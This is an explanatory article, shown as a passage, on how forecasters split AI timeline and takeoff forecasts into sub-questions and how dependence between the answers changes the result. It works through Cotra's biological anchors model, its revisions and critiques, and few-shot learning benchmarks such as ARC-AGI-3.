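# Splitting forecasts of AI timelines and takeoff into sub-questions, and the dependence between the answers

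## Timelines, takeoff and the probability rules that link sub-questions

An AI timeline is a forecast of when artificial intelligence will reach a stated level of capability, such as the ability to do all of the programming at a leading AI company. A takeoff forecast estimates how long AI will take to get from such a level to a much higher one. Most forecasters split each of these questions into smaller ones, for instance about computing power, the pace of algorithmic improvement or company investment, and then combine the answers by a stated rule. This method is usually called decomposition. The combined forecast can depend heavily on whether the forecaster treats the smaller answers as independent, meaning that learning one of them would not change the forecast of another.

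### What the forecasts ask and why forecasters split them

Forecasters have no standard start and end points for timelines and takeoff. Daniel Kokotajlo and colleagues, in *AI Futures Timelines and Takeoff Model* (2025), track a series of milestones. The first is the Automated Coder, an AI that can replace a leading AI project's whole coding staff. The next is the Superhuman AI Researcher, which makes the human researchers unnecessary as well. They place artificial superintelligence well beyond both, twice as far above the best humans as the best humans are above the median professional at virtually all cognitive tasks. Their timeline ends at the Automated Coder, and their takeoff runs from there to superintelligence.

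Tom Davidson measures takeoff over a different period in a 2023 report for Open Philanthropy (now Coefficient Giving). His takeoff begins when AI could readily perform 20% of cognitive tasks, weighted by their economic value in 2020, and ends when it could perform all of them. He calls the 20% threshold fairly arbitrary. A one-off success such as automated driving could meet a 5% threshold, and by 50% AI might already be transforming the economy. In Nick Bostrom's book *Superintelligence*, takeoff starts at human-level AI, roughly where Davidson's ends. A forecast of a "three-year takeoff" therefore means little unless the reader knows which definition it uses.

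Forecasters split questions about AI timelines and takeoff partly because the whole questions are so hard to answer. Sempere, in *Hurdles of using forecasting as a tool for making sense of AI*, points out that forecasters improve by predicting, checking and correcting, which they can do very few times with questions that take decades to resolve. The milestones are also vague. Sempere's colleague Misha Yagudin knows of at least five different definitions of "human-level AGI". Smaller questions can resolve sooner and be defined more precisely. The RAND Forecasting Initiative's *Issue Decomposition* (2022) describes a way to find them. Analysts break a broad issue into the "drivers" that influence it, then break each driver into "signals", which are specific events or measurements that people can forecast and later check.

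Splitting a forecast also exposes the reasoning behind it. Kokotajlo and colleagues admit that many of their model's inputs are intuitive guesses, but a reader who rejects a guess can change it and see how the forecast date changes. The philosopher Joe Carlsmith, answering critics of his *Draft report on existential risk from power-seeking AI*, argued that not splitting a claim risks hiding how many separate things must all be true for it to hold.

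The remaining step is to combine the forecasts for the sub-questions, which the RAND Forecasting Initiative calls recomposition. RAND relies largely on managers, analysts and subject experts to judge how the forecasts interact. People who forecast AI progress more often combine them arithmetically.

### Four ways of recombining the answers

The simplest is to multiply the probabilities of steps that must all happen. Carlsmith does this in *Is Power-Seeking AI an Existential Risk?* (2022), where he assigns a probability to each premise of an argument that ends in catastrophe. The rule behind it is the chain rule, which for three events reads

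P(A and B and C) = P(A) × P(B|A) × P(C|A,B)

Here P(B|A) is the conditional probability of B given that A has happened, and P(C|A,B) is the probability of C given both. The chain rule is always true, but the shortcut P(A) × P(B) × P(C) is true only if the events are independent. The two are easy to confuse because a forecaster can write "given the previous steps" beside each number while still thinking of each step on its own. Critics call this error, and the low totals it produces, the multiple-stage fallacy. The product also covers only one route to the outcome, so if the outcome could happen without step B, its probability is higher than the product.

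A second way to forecast timelines is to add up the lengths of successive stages. *AI 2027*, a forecast from Kokotajlo's group in April 2025, used this method for takeoff. The forecasters listed milestones, estimated how long human researchers alone would need to get from each one to the next, and then shortened those estimates to account for help from AI. The average total length is the sum of the average stage lengths, whether or not the stages are independent. Medians and most likely values do not add up in this way.

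A forecaster can instead average over scenarios. The law of total probability says that if exactly one of the scenarios S₁, S₂ and so on must occur, then

P(A) = P(A|S₁)P(S₁) + P(A|S₂)P(S₂) + …

The law is also useful for reading forecasts. In *Q2.5 2026 Timelines Update* (2026), Kokotajlo and colleagues forecast what will happen if AI development goes as fast as is technically feasible, with no government slowing it down. On that condition, one of them gives the Automated Coder a 60% chance of arriving by January 2030. Someone who thinks there is a 25% chance of a deliberate slowdown, and a 20% chance of the milestone by that date if the slowdown happens, should expect it with probability 0.75 × 0.60 + 0.25 × 0.20, or 50%. The update also averages across three methods of estimating when the Automated Coder will arrive, based on the length of coding tasks that AI can complete, how much AI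 speeds up programmers, and AI companies' revenue. Each forecaster mixes the three resulting distributions using their own weights.

The most flexible method is to build a model, a set of equations that turns inputs such as the growth of computing power into a date, and to give each input a range of values instead of a single number. A model can include feedback, such as better AI speeding up the research that produces better AI, which can't easily be represented as a product of steps or a plain sum of stages. But a model is also more complex, and dependence can enter unnoticed in more places.

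### When all the steps must happen

If a forecast requires four steps, each with a probability of 60%, and the steps are independent, the chance that all four happen is 0.6 × 0.6 × 0.6 × 0.6, or about 13%.

Now suppose the steps have a common cause, a shared factor that makes them tend to turn out the same way. Half of the possible worlds are "easy", perhaps because today's methods carry over to every remaining problem, and each step has a 90% chance of success. The other half are "hard", and each step has a 30% chance. Someone who does not know which kind of world this is should still give each step 60%, the average of the two. But the chance that all four steps succeed is 0.9⁴ = 66% in an easy world and 0.3⁴ = 0.8% in a hard one, which averages to 33%. That is more than two and a half times the 0.6⁴ = 13% for independent steps, even though the estimate for each step is still 60%.

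A forecaster who applies the chain rule properly gets the same 33%. Each success is evidence that the world is easy, so each conditional probability should be higher than the one before.

| Steps that have succeeded so far | Probability that the world is easy | Probability of the next step |
|---|---|---|
| None | 50% | 60% |
| One | 75% | 75% |
| Two | 90% | 84% |
| Three | 96% | 88% |

Multiplying the last column gives 33%. The lower rows are the hard ones for a human forecaster. To write 88% for the fourth step, a forecaster has to imagine having been pleasantly surprised by the first three and revise their whole picture of the world accordingly, and it is much more natural to keep writing 60%. Forecasters can also ask experts for these conditional probabilities directly.

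Dependence can also lower a forecast. Suppose the four items are rival approaches to one problem, and a single success is enough. With independence, the chance of at least one success is 1 − 0.4⁴, or 97%. With easy and hard worlds it falls to 88%, because all four approaches fail 24% of the time in a hard world. The expected number of successes is 2.4 out of four in both cases, but the common cause makes two or three successes less likely and extreme results more likely.

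Four separate probabilities of 60% are therefore compatible with a combined probability of 13%, 33%, or other values. To determine which value is right, a forecaster needs the joint distribution, which gives the probability of every combination of outcomes.

### When the stages add up

Dependence works differently on a sum. The usual measure of it here is the correlation, a number between −1 and 1 that describes how closely two quantities move together. Independent quantities have a correlation of zero, although a correlation of zero does not guarantee independence. The spread of a quantity is its standard deviation, σ, and the square of that is its variance. For a total of several stages,

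Var(total) = sum of the variances + 2 × sum over all pairs of (r × σᵢ × σⱼ)

where r is the correlation within the pair. If all n stages have the same standard deviation and every pair has the same correlation, this shrinks to the formula that Harris (2023), in *One Number to Correlate Them All*, gives for the cost estimates of large projects:

Var(total) = n × σ² × (1 + (n − 1) × r)

If reaching a milestone takes four successive stages, each with an average length of 5 years and a standard deviation of 2 years, the average total is 20 years whatever the correlation between stages. If the stages are independent, the variance of the total is 4 × 4 = 16 and the standard deviation is only 4 years, because quick stages often offset slow ones. If the correlation between each pair of stages is 0.5, the variance is 16 × 2.5 = 40 and the standard deviation is 6.3 years. If the stages are perfectly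 correlated, this offsetting disappears and the standard deviation is 8 years.

These forecasts have the same central date but different tails, which matters to anyone preparing for an early arrival. If the total follows a bell curve with an average of 20 years, the chance that the milestone arrives within 12 years is 2% with independent stages, 10% with a correlation of 0.5 and 16% with perfect correlation.

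Longer chains are more sensitive to correlation. In Harris's table, a correlation of just 0.1 among ten items nearly doubles the variance of their total, from 10σ² to 19σ². A correlation of 0.3 raises it to 37σ², which makes the standard deviation nearly twice what it would be if the items were independent. So a forecaster who splits a timeline into ten stages and calls them "almost independent" may end up with a range much too narrow.

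Correlation can also be negative, and for AI the sign is open to dispute. *AI Futures Timelines and Takeoff Model* tends to pair short timelines with fast takeoffs, in part because the modellers specified a correlation between how quickly AI improves at coding and how quickly it improves at choosing research directions. Kokotajlo is not sure that this is right. He suggests that if the first milestone comes late, vast amounts of computing power will have built up by then and takeoff could be extremely fast, so a long first stage would go with a short second one. The sign of the correlation affects how uncertain the date of superintelligence is. If each stage has a standard deviation of 2 years, the date at the end of the second has a standard deviation of 3.5 years at a correlation of 0.5, but only 2 years at −0.5.

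### Monte Carlo simulation

Formulas like these become impractical once a model has dozens of inputs and feedback between them. Forecasters then use Monte Carlo simulation, as analysts do in ordinary project budgeting. In an example from a US Government Accountability Office (GAO) budgeting guide, an analyst estimates the cost of 32 unmanned aircraft from seven elements, such as airframe, engine and software, and gives each a minimum, a most likely and a maximum cost. In the method described in GAO's *Cost Risk Analysis Data and Methods*, the computer draws a random value for each element from its range, records the total, and repeats this thousands of times. The share of runs with a total below a given amount is the estimated probability that the programme will cost less than that amount.

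The example also shows why adding up the most likely costs tends to underestimate the total. They sum to $2.47 billion, but in the simulation the programme has only about a 15% chance of costing that little, and the median is $2.61 billion. This is because the ranges are lopsided. Software, for example, will most likely cost about $36 million per aircraft and cannot cost much less than $32 million, but it could cost as much as $52 million. Stages of technical progress can plausibly also overrun by far more than they can come in early, in which case adding up their most likely durations will tend to give a timeline that is too short.

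Davidson's takeoff model is an AI example. The analysis drew 10,000 samples of the model's inputs, according to Epoch AI's *An Interactive Model of AI Takeoff Speeds*. With Davidson's settings, the published *Monte Carlo analysis* has a median of 2038 for the year in which AI can automate 20% of the economy's tasks and 2043 for 100%. (More recent data would make these dates much earlier.) The median length of takeoff across the runs is 2.9 years, although the two median dates are five years apart. The figures differ because a minority of runs have very long takeoffs, a tenth of them 12.5 years or more, and because the run in the middle for one question need not be in the middle for the other. Calculating the median length correctly requires the individual runs, which keep each start date paired with its own end date. Together the runs form a joint distribution, which Davidson's report plots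 with the date of full automation on one axis and the length of takeoff on the other.

A forecaster who has a simulation draw every input separately has assumed that the inputs are independent, often without meaning to. GAO's *Correlation between Cost Elements* gives the example of a contractor whose productivity affects several cost elements at once, so that they all come out expensive together or cheap together. Separate draws often pair a low value for one element with a high value for another, and these offset each other, so the simulated total varies too little. When the analysts put a correlation of 0.9 between related elements of the aircraft example, the middle result hardly moved, from $2.611 billion to $2.612 billion, while the cost at the 80th percentile rose by $24 million, less than 1% of the total. The effect can therefore be small, but GAO still advises that correlation "should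 never be ignored", because leaving it out creates false confidence.

An analyst can add dependence to a model in several ways. The best, where possible, is to build in the link so that one uncertain quantity feeds into everything that depends on it. For example, if training costs are a multiple of hardware costs, a high draw for hardware costs raises both. Another way is to draw the shared factor once per run and apply it to every element it affects, as the easy and hard worlds did above. Failing that, the analyst can enter a correlation directly, but data for choosing it are often missing, and suggested values vary widely. GAO cites a handbook from the US Defense Department and NASA that uses 0.3 as a default and reports that academic papers have proposed 0.25, 0.45 and 0.63.

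The model in *AI Futures Timelines and Takeoff Model* has 33 parameters. *A simpler AI timelines model predicts 99% AI R&D automation in ~2032* (2026), from METR, a research organisation that measures what AI systems can do, criticises the model because one parameter alone could move the Automated Coder from 2028 to 2049. That parameter determines whether each doubling in the length of tasks AI can complete comes more easily than the last. When a single input has that much influence, getting it right matters much more than the correlations among the other 32. METR's alternative has eight parameters, which at least makes it easier to see which inputs most affect the forecast.

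### Shared causes and shared errors

So far "dependence" has covered two things. Events can depend on each other. For example, a chip shortage would delay both the training of larger models and the experiments that lead to better algorithms. A forecaster's errors can also depend on each other, even when the events do not. Someone who trusts one benchmark too much will be too optimistic about every step they estimated from it.

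Engineers who calculate the risk of nuclear accidents have long distinguished between these two kinds of dependence. *How to Treat SOKC Effects in PSA Quantification* (Choi, 2017) lists common-cause failures and correlated data as separate challenges to the assumption of independence. In a common-cause failure, a single event disables several components. Data are correlated when the analyst has estimated the failure rates of several components from the same pool of experience. The US Nuclear Regulatory Commission makes a related distinction between aleatory uncertainty, the randomness of events, which more knowledge cannot reduce, and epistemic uncertainty, the analyst's lack of knowledge. Its guidance requires analysts to correlate the uncertainties in two probabilities when both are based on the same data.

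The reason is easy to see with two pumps of the same type. Say that, once the failure rate p is known, the pumps fail independently. The analyst does not know p, but whatever it is, it is the same for both. The probability that both fail is then the average of p², and

average of p² = (average of p)² + variance of p

Squaring the best estimate of p leaves out the second term, the variance of p, so the answer is too low unless p is known exactly. The Electric Power Research Institute (EPRI)'s remedy is to draw the failure rate once in each run of the simulation and use that value for every pump. The same arithmetic applies to the easy and hard worlds, where the average success rate was 0.6 and its variance was 0.09, so two steps both succeed with probability 0.36 + 0.09 = 0.45.

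The arithmetic is the same for both kinds of dependence, but they respond differently to evidence. EPRI observes that the effect of shared data shrinks as a plant collects separate records for its different pumps. Similarly, a forecaster who finds a separate source of evidence for each step will make errors that are less alike. But a chip shortage can still delay two things at once, however much evidence the forecaster collects.

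In nuclear plants the shared-data effect is usually modest. In several plant models that EPRI surveyed, it raised the estimated frequency of core damage by less than 10%, though it can be large for particular accidents, such as several valves rupturing together. According to Choi, the figure is low because many different contributors make up the total and plants have data of their own. The effect should be a good deal larger in AI forecasts, because the whole result depends on a handful of steps, there is little data, and often one person has estimated every step from the same general impression of how fast the field is moving.

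The same problem arises when several methods agree. In *Q2.5 2026 Timelines Update*, Kokotajlo finds it striking that his three methods for dating the Automated Coder "gave basically the same answer, independently", and this makes him somewhat more confident. He calls them independent because he guessed the inputs for each method first, without working out the resulting dates in his head. But he made all the guesses himself, and the same model, with the same assumptions about the growth of computing power, turned them into dates. The forecasters also acknowledge that they may have unconsciously favoured inputs that confirmed their existing views. *Evaluation of Data with Systematic Errors* describes the same difficulty in physics, where repeating a measurement mainly reduces random errors and leaves systematic ones in place.

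Harris's formula gives an idea of how much evidence the agreement provides. Averaging n equally good estimates whose errors have correlation r is as informative as averaging n / (1 + (n − 1) × r) independent ones. If r is 0.5, which is a guess but not an extreme one, Kokotajlo's three methods are as informative as 1.5 independent ones. Even with a hundred more methods at the same correlation, the total would be equivalent to fewer than two.

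## The biological anchors model: computing power needed against computing power available

Ajeya Cotra's *Forecasting TAI with biological anchors* (2020), written for Open Philanthropy, was the best-known AI timeline forecast of the early 2020s. Its core is an average over scenarios that Cotra took from biology. In a 2021 podcast interview, AXRP's *Forecasting Transformative AI*, she defines transformative AI (TAI) as AI that makes the economy grow ten times faster.

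Cotra replaced the question of when such AI will arrive with the narrower question of when a developer will be able to afford the computation to train it. She split that into how much computation the training would take using the methods of 2020, and how much a developer will be able to buy in each later year as chips get cheaper, budgets grow and methods improve. She measured both in FLOP, or single arithmetic operations. The largest training runs of 2020 took about 10²³ FLOP.

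### The computation needed

Nobody had trained a transformative model, so Cotra looked for processes in nature that had produced something comparable. Her lowest estimate comes from a human childhood. If a brain performs 10¹⁵ FLOP per second and takes a billion seconds, about 32 years, to reach its peak, the total is 10²⁴ FLOP. She multiplied this by 1,000, partly because machine learning needs far more data than a person does. She then raised the median to 10²⁸ FLOP because companies could already afford much smaller training runs and none had produced transformative AI. Her highest estimate comes from evolution. Cotra assumed that the average ancestor was about as complex as a nematode worm and performed 10⁴ FLOP per second, and that 10²¹ ancestors were alive at any time for 10¹⁶ seconds, which gives a total of 10⁴¹ FLOP.

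These two estimates, the "lifetime" and "evolution" anchors, are 13 orders of magnitude apart even after both adjustments. Cotra gave most of her weight to three "neural network" anchors in between, which base only the model's size on the brain. The model uses 10¹⁶ FLOP per second of experience, ten times her estimate for the brain. It has about 3 × 10¹⁴ parameters (the numbers that training adjusts), based on the typical ratio of parameters to computation in current networks. A sixth anchor assumes the same computation per second but only 7.5 × 10⁸ parameters, one for each byte of the human genome.

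### Effective horizon length

The three neural network anchors differ only in effective horizon length, which is roughly the amount of experience it takes to tell whether a small change to the model made it better or worse. The horizon is very short for a language model that predicts the next word, because each prediction can be scored almost at once, but it is years long for a model that spends years on a proof or a novel and is scored only at the end. Cotra measures horizon length in subjective seconds, where one subjective second is the time a model takes to process what a person would process in a second, such as three or four written words.

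Her formula for the training requirement, with central values for the constants, is

training FLOP = F × H × 1,700 × P^0.8

where F is the computation per subjective second, H the horizon in subjective seconds and P the number of parameters. The last part, 1,700 × P^0.8, is the number of learning signals the model needs. For 3 × 10¹⁴ parameters this is 6.5 × 10¹⁴, or about two per parameter.

With a short horizon of 32 seconds, the formula gives 10¹⁶ × 32 × 6.5 × 10¹⁴ = 2 × 10³² FLOP. With a long horizon of one year, or 3.2 × 10⁷ seconds, it gives 2 × 10³⁸, a million times as much. The number of signals is the same in both cases, but each signal requires more experience with the long horizon. The model needs about 660 million years of experience in total with the short horizon and 650 trillion years with the long one. Cotra's own medians are somewhat lower, at 10³¹ and 10³⁸, because she used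 distributions for the inputs instead of single values.

She did build one dependence into this side of the model by making P increase with F, since bigger models have more parameters. An extra order of magnitude in F then adds about 1.8 orders of magnitude to the training requirement, 1 directly and 0.8 through the data. If she had drawn F and P independently, the spread from these two inputs would have been almost 30% narrower.

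Why would anyone need a horizon of a year? Cotra thought that a transformative model would have to pick up new skills about as efficiently as a person, which the standard training algorithm did not come close to doing. Developers might therefore have to train a model at learning itself. To find out which of two models learns a skill faster, they would have to let both of them learn it, and for a hard skill that takes months. Evolution worked with signals of about that length, since it selected good learners over generations of months or years. As a small example, she estimated that a model with 3 billion parameters and a horizon of one hour could learn to master new video games as fast as people do for 2 × 10²⁵ FLOP, or $200 million in 2020. She wasn't surprised that nobody had done it. (The next section takes up how efficiently current systems learn.)

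Models can also learn some long tasks with short horizons. A human overseer can approve sensible first steps without waiting for the result, and a long argument can consist of short steps that a model learns one at a time. OpenAI's Dota 2 system, with a horizon of about two minutes, beat people at a game lasting about 20 minutes. Cotra called the horizon her biggest source of uncertainty. In one of her examples, 80% of the training goes to skills with the shortest horizon, 80% of what is left goes to the next shortest, and so on up to 32 years, which gives an overall horizon of 15 minutes. Changing the share to 20% raises the overall horizon to 4.4 years, and training then takes about 150,000 times as much computing power.

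### From affordable computation to a yearly probability

Hadshar's *XPT forecasts on (some) biological anchors inputs* gives Cotra's inputs for the computing power available, with her reasons, and compares them with the answers from a forecasting tournament. Cotra assumed that by 2025 a developer would spend $1 billion on computation for its largest training run, at 4 × 10¹⁷ FLOP per dollar. Spending would then double every two years until it reached 1% of the GDP of the largest economy, a ceiling she based on the Manhattan and Apollo projects. The price of computation would halve every 2.5 years, and better algorithms would halve the amount required every 2 to 3.5 years, depending on the anchor, with a limit on each.

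Under these assumptions, $1 billion at 4 × 10¹⁷ FLOP per dollar buys 4 × 10²⁶ FLOP in 2025. By 2050 the price has halved ten times, so a dollar buys about 4 × 10²⁰ FLOP. Spending has reached its ceiling, by then about $500 billion, which buys 2 × 10³² FLOP. The last column of the table applies Cotra's rates of algorithmic progress to each anchor from 2025 on.

| Anchor | Weight | Median FLOP needed, 2020 methods | Median FLOP needed, 2050 methods |
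|---|---|---|---|
| Lifetime | 5% | 10²⁸ | 10²⁶ |
| Neural network, short horizon | 20% | 10³¹ | 10²⁹ |
| Genome | 10% | 3 × 10³³ | 10³¹ |
| Neural network, medium horizon | 30% | 3 × 10³⁴ | 3 × 10³¹ |
| Neural network, long horizon | 15% | 10³⁸ | 2 × 10³⁴ |
| Evolution | 10% | 10⁴¹ | 2 × 10³⁷ |
| More than any of these | 10% | – | – |

The probability for a given year is then the law of total probability, with the weights as the probabilities of the scenarios:

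P(affordable by year t) = sum over anchors of weight × P(FLOP needed in year t ≤ FLOP affordable in year t)

Cotra's full calculation gives a probability of 46% for 2050. If each anchor were a single number, the first four would be within reach by then and the probability would be 65%. The full calculation gives less because each anchor is a distribution many orders of magnitude wide, and a good part of the medium-horizon distribution, for instance, still lies above 2 × 10³². The calculation gives about 8% for 2030 and 78% for 2100, so the probability rises by about two percentage points a year between 2030 and 2050, and by about two-thirds of a point a year after that. It can never pass 90%, because Cotra treats the last row of the table as "not this century". According to Epoch AI's *Grokking Bioanchors*, a visual guide to the model, the probability crosses 50% in 2052, which Cotra rounded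 to 2050.

The model estimates the probability that someone could afford the necessary training run by a given year. Cotra thought this overstated the probability that transformative AI would be developed in the near future, because obstacles such as regulation could delay it, and understated the probability for the distant future, because researchers would probably have found other ways to build it by then.

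### Inputs that the model keeps apart

The model uses the same spending path however capable the resulting systems are, but companies decide what to spend on the next system after seeing what the last one can do. Cotra's argument for spending of $100 billion by 2040 starts from a developer that has already spent $1 billion and is motivated by the prospect of building a transformative model. The forecast depends on those conditions, but the model applies it under every anchor, including those on which systems trained in the 2030s would still use many orders of magnitude less computing power than a transformative model needs.

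At the medians, Cotra's inputs make the short-horizon requirement affordable in about 2037 and the long-horizon one in about 2063. These dates change if spending depends on which requirement is correct. Suppose that if short horizons are enough, impressive early results cause spending to double every year, which moves the first date to 2034. If long horizons are necessary, investors lose patience in 2035 and spending stays at $32 billion, which moves the second date to 2074. The gap between the dates grows from 26 years to 40, so a forecast that ignores the link between spending and the compute requirement is too narrow at both ends. The effect on the median is less clear, since the link makes some dates earlier and others later.

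Cotra also multiplied dollars by FLOP per dollar as if neither affected the other. In the short run, a rush for chips makes them scarce, so each extra dollar buys less computing power than the model implies, and the model's dates are too early. Over decades, high sales pay for new factories and chip research, so prices fall sooner and the dates are too late. The second effect is probably larger in a forecast that runs to 2100. Scarcity also narrows the range of dates by dampening a spending boom, while the research widens it by amplifying the boom.

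Algorithmic progress and the computing requirement partly depend on each other. Cotra reasoned that if training AI already takes little computing power, there is less left to save, so she let the lifetime requirement fall by a factor of at most 100 and the evolution requirement by up to 100,000. This brings the extreme anchors three orders of magnitude closer together, which narrows the range of dates. She left out the possibility that research shortens the horizon, although she expected the tricks for doing so to work better in 2030 or 2040 than in 2020, and wrote that a more accurate model would shift probability towards short horizons over time. This omission makes the forecast too late. Moving ten percentage points of weight from the long horizon to the short one by 2050 would add up to ten points to the 46%.

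Marius Hobbhahn of Apollo Research, an AI safety organisation, objected that Cotra had entered the halving times for price and algorithms as single values, which made the model overconfident. A fixed input can't be correlated with any other input, and the effect of an error in a growth rate increases every year.

### The 2022 revision

Cotra moved her median to about 2040 in *Two-year update on my personal AI timelines* (2022), with a 15% chance by 2030, 35% by 2036 and 60% by 2050. In 2020 she had given 15% by 2036.

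The most important reason was that she had lowered her bar for transformative AI. She had pictured a system that could do almost everything a remote worker does, especially scientific research. She now thought it would be enough to automate most of AI research, since the resulting systems could then automate the rest. (Davidson's takeoff model, described below, makes this feedback explicit.) This change affected both model size and horizon length, because automating a single field should take a smaller model and programming seemed to her unusually easy to learn with short horizons. She no longer thought that the first transformative systems would need to learn new skills as efficiently as people. She also gave explicit weight to a new anchor, a language model scaled up to about the size of a brain, with a horizon of about one second.

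Another correction concerned the price of computation. A newer chip gave about 2.5 times as much computation per dollar as the one in her report, large companies paid about 2.5 times less than the list price, and developers had learned to use about 1.5 times as much of each chip's capacity. Together these made computation nearly ten times cheaper than she had assumed, equivalent to two to three years of growth at her rates. She also accepted that investment in research would respond to profits, and saw that deep learning had kept improving with scale. In the other direction, after a fall in technology shares she thought a billion-dollar training run by 2025 was slightly less likely.

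Readers of the update found it odd that its probability of transformative AI rises by almost four percentage points a year between 2036 and 2040 but only one point a year in the decade after. Cotra's defense was roughly that if tens of billions of dollars haven't produced transformative AI by the 2040s, budgets can't keep growing at the same rate, so progress will slow. One reader accepted that progress would slow but pointed out that nobody can be sure this will happen right around 2040, and that this uncertainty would smooth out the drop.

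### How the inputs turned out

By 2026 there were several years of data to compare with the forecast. In Astral Codex Ten's *What Happened With Bio Anchors?* (2026), the blogger Scott Alexander uses figures that John Crox compiled in 2025 from Epoch AI's research. The computation in the largest training runs was growing about 3.6 times a year, and algorithms were becoming about 3 times more efficient each year. The product, effective compute, was growing 10.7 times a year. Cotra's inputs for the years after 2025 multiply to between 2.3 and 2.6. (Alexander's own figure for what she and Davidson expected is 3.6, which is too high for her.)

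Cotra was close on spending and on the price of chips. Companies also let training runs go on for longer, which she had not modelled, but most of the gap comes from algorithms. She assumed they would improve by only 1.2 to 1.4 times a year. She had started from a study of image classifiers, which found that the computation needed for a fixed result halved every 16 months, but chose a slower rate because she expected progress to be harder on a broad task than on a narrow benchmark. Even the study's rate, about 1.7 times a year, would have been much too low. Later research found that measured progress can differ tenfold between tasks and is faster on hard ones, where there is more left to gain. Cotra had warned that she spent less time on algorithmic progress than on any other part of the model.

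With Cotra's inputs, the compute required at the median of her medium-horizon anchor becomes available in about 2044. If effective compute instead starts at 10²³ FLOP in 2020 and grows 10.7 times a year, it reaches that level in about 2031. Crox's recalculation of Davidson's similarly structured model gives 2030.

Faster growth also makes errors in the biological estimates matter less. On Cotra's inputs, a millionfold error in the requirement, which is the whole difference between a short and a long horizon, moves the date by about 15 years, and by more once spending reaches its ceiling. With growth of 10.7 times a year, the same error moves the date by six years. Alexander makes the related point that keeping only the brain-sized anchor with a horizon of hours to days hardly changes the forecast, because the high and low anchors cancel out.

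He also argues that the short-horizon anchor is now ruled out, because AI systems were already completing tasks that take people hours and had still not become transformative. This confuses the length of task a finished system can complete, which METR measures, with Cotra's horizon, which is the amount of experience needed for each learning signal in training. If a system trained mostly to predict the next word can complete programming tasks that take people hours, that is, if anything, evidence that training with short horizons can produce systems capable of long tasks.

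### Objections to the biological comparisons

Eliezer Yudkowsky, one of the earliest writers on the dangers of AI, rejected the whole method, as Astral Codex Ten's *Biological Anchors* (2022) recounts. He didn't trust the anchors, and he expected researchers to make them irrelevant by finding a new approach to AI, well before 2050 because so many people were looking for one. Holden Karnofsky, in *"Biological anchors" is about bounding, not pinpointing, AI timelines*, concedes that the model "acts as if" developers will build AI by brute force, but he values it as a bound. If brute force will be affordable by a certain date, a cleverer method should not take longer. That is a fair defence of the model as a rough latest date, but Cotra also used it for her median, and the objection still applies there. Timelines have since become shorter, so Yudkowsky looks right about the direction of the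 error, but so far the reason is that the existing approach improved faster than Cotra expected, not that a new one appeared.

Other critics doubt that brain size is the right guide to model size. A brain can get more data only by living longer or taking in more each second, and both are close to fixed. One reader of Cotra's update argued that evolution may have compensated with a bigger brain than the task requires, so a smaller model with more data could match it. The argument came up because of a 2022 finding, known as Chinchilla, that developers had been training models on too little data for their size. Cotra counted this as a reason for later dates, because she had set the model's size by comparison with the brain, so more data per parameter meant more computation. Another reader argued that the finding should instead point to earlier dates, since a better training method can only reduce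 the computation AI needs. Chinchilla lowers the computation needed to reach a given level of performance, although it raises the computation needed to train a model of a given size. The second reader seems to be right, because performance is what makes AI transformative.

Kokotajlo has a similar complaint. In the dialogue *AI Timelines*, he puts the computing power needed a few orders of magnitude lower than Cotra does, because he gives less weight to the brain as an anchor and to long-horizon training. He expects that a lot of training on short tasks, with a little on long ones, will be enough after a few years of tinkering.

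Critics have argued both that the evolution anchor is too low and that it is too high. *A concern about the evolutionary anchor*, a post on the Effective Altruism Forum, points out that Cotra counted the computation in animals' brains but not the computation needed to simulate their environment, which might be just as large. Cotra expected environments to take much less computation to run than the models in them. She also thought evolution was very wasteful, with populations far larger than the search required and a noisy signal of fitness. AlphaStar, an AI that plays the game StarCraft at a professional level, took less computation to train than the world's animals performed in one second of evolutionary history. By the logic of the anchor, it should have been about as capable as the first animals with neurons.

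David Roodman, an economist who reviewed a draft in 2020, objected mainly to Cotra's "ecumenical" way of combining the anchors. Readers of *Roodman's thoughts on biological anchors*, which quotes his criticism, discuss the alternative of treating the anchors as several measurements of one quantity and weighting each by its precision. For two anchors centred on 10³¹ and 10³⁸, each with a standard deviation of three orders of magnitude, Cotra's method with equal weights gives a combined standard deviation of 4.6 orders, and the alternative gives 2.1. But precision weighting assumes that the errors are independent, and Cotra's anchors all rest on the same rough conversion from the firing of synapses to FLOP, so an error there would shift them all in the same direction. Her weighted average avoids this assumption because it treats the anchors as rival hypotheses of which only one is correct,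 though she chose the weights by judgement.

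## Few-shot and small-sample learning as a sub-question

In 2022, Cotra moved her forecast earlier, partly because she stopped expecting the first transformative models to need human-like learning efficiency. How well AI learns from little data can therefore shift a timeline by years. Learning from little data covers at least three abilities, which researchers measure differently, though forecasters often treat it as one question.

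In-context learning means learning a task from the examples or recent experience in a model's input, while its parameters stay fixed. Training data efficiency is how little text or practice a developer needs to train a model to a given level. Continual learning means improving over weeks or months of use, either by updating the parameters or by keeping notes and files. A system can be good at one of these and bad at another. For example, a model that needed trillions of words of training text may learn an unfamiliar file format from two examples, but lose that ability when the conversation ends.

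### Learning in context

*Language Models are Few-Shot Learners* (2020), which introduced OpenAI's language model GPT-3, made in-context learning well known. The researchers put solved examples of a task into the prompt, typically 10 to 100, and compared the results with those from one example or none. On CoQA, a conversational question-answering test, GPT-3 scored 81.5 without examples, 84.0 with one and 85.0 with several. Across 42 benchmarks, larger models gained more from the examples than smaller ones.

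The model got most of its CoQA score without seeing any examples, so the examples can't have taught it much about answering questions. Cotra argued similarly in 2023 that GPT-3 already knew English and French, and learned from the prompt only that its current task was to translate one into the other. A test of learning rather than recall needs tasks that are new to the model.

The ARC Prize Foundation, which runs AI benchmarks and competitions, designed ARC-AGI-3 with this in mind. Its technical report, *ARC Prize 2025* (2026), promised hundreds of never-before-seen environments and the first formal comparison of how efficiently people and AI learn them. The environments are small turn-based games without instructions, so a player has to learn the rules and how to win by trial and error. The scoring method in *ARC-AGI-3* (2026) divides the number of actions a good human player needed for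 a level by the number the AI needed, then squares the result. An AI that takes 100 actions where the person took 10 scores 1%. The human figures come from members of the public in San Francisco, who had one attempt at each game, according to ARC Prize's *Measuring Human Performance on ARC-AGI-3*.

By September 2026, OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra had nearly solved ARC-AGI-3. ARC Prize's *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3* reports a score of 99.9% with a harness (the software that connects a model to a test) that preserves the model's reasoning between moves, and 62.7% with one that keeps only the notes the model chooses to save. The model used fewer actions than the median human on 96% of levels. OpenAI's *How enabling two settings tripled our scores on the ARC-AGI-3 benchmark* (2026) had already described a similar effect for an earlier model, GPT-5.6 Sol, whose score on the public games rose from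 13.3% to 38.3% when it could keep its earlier reasoning.

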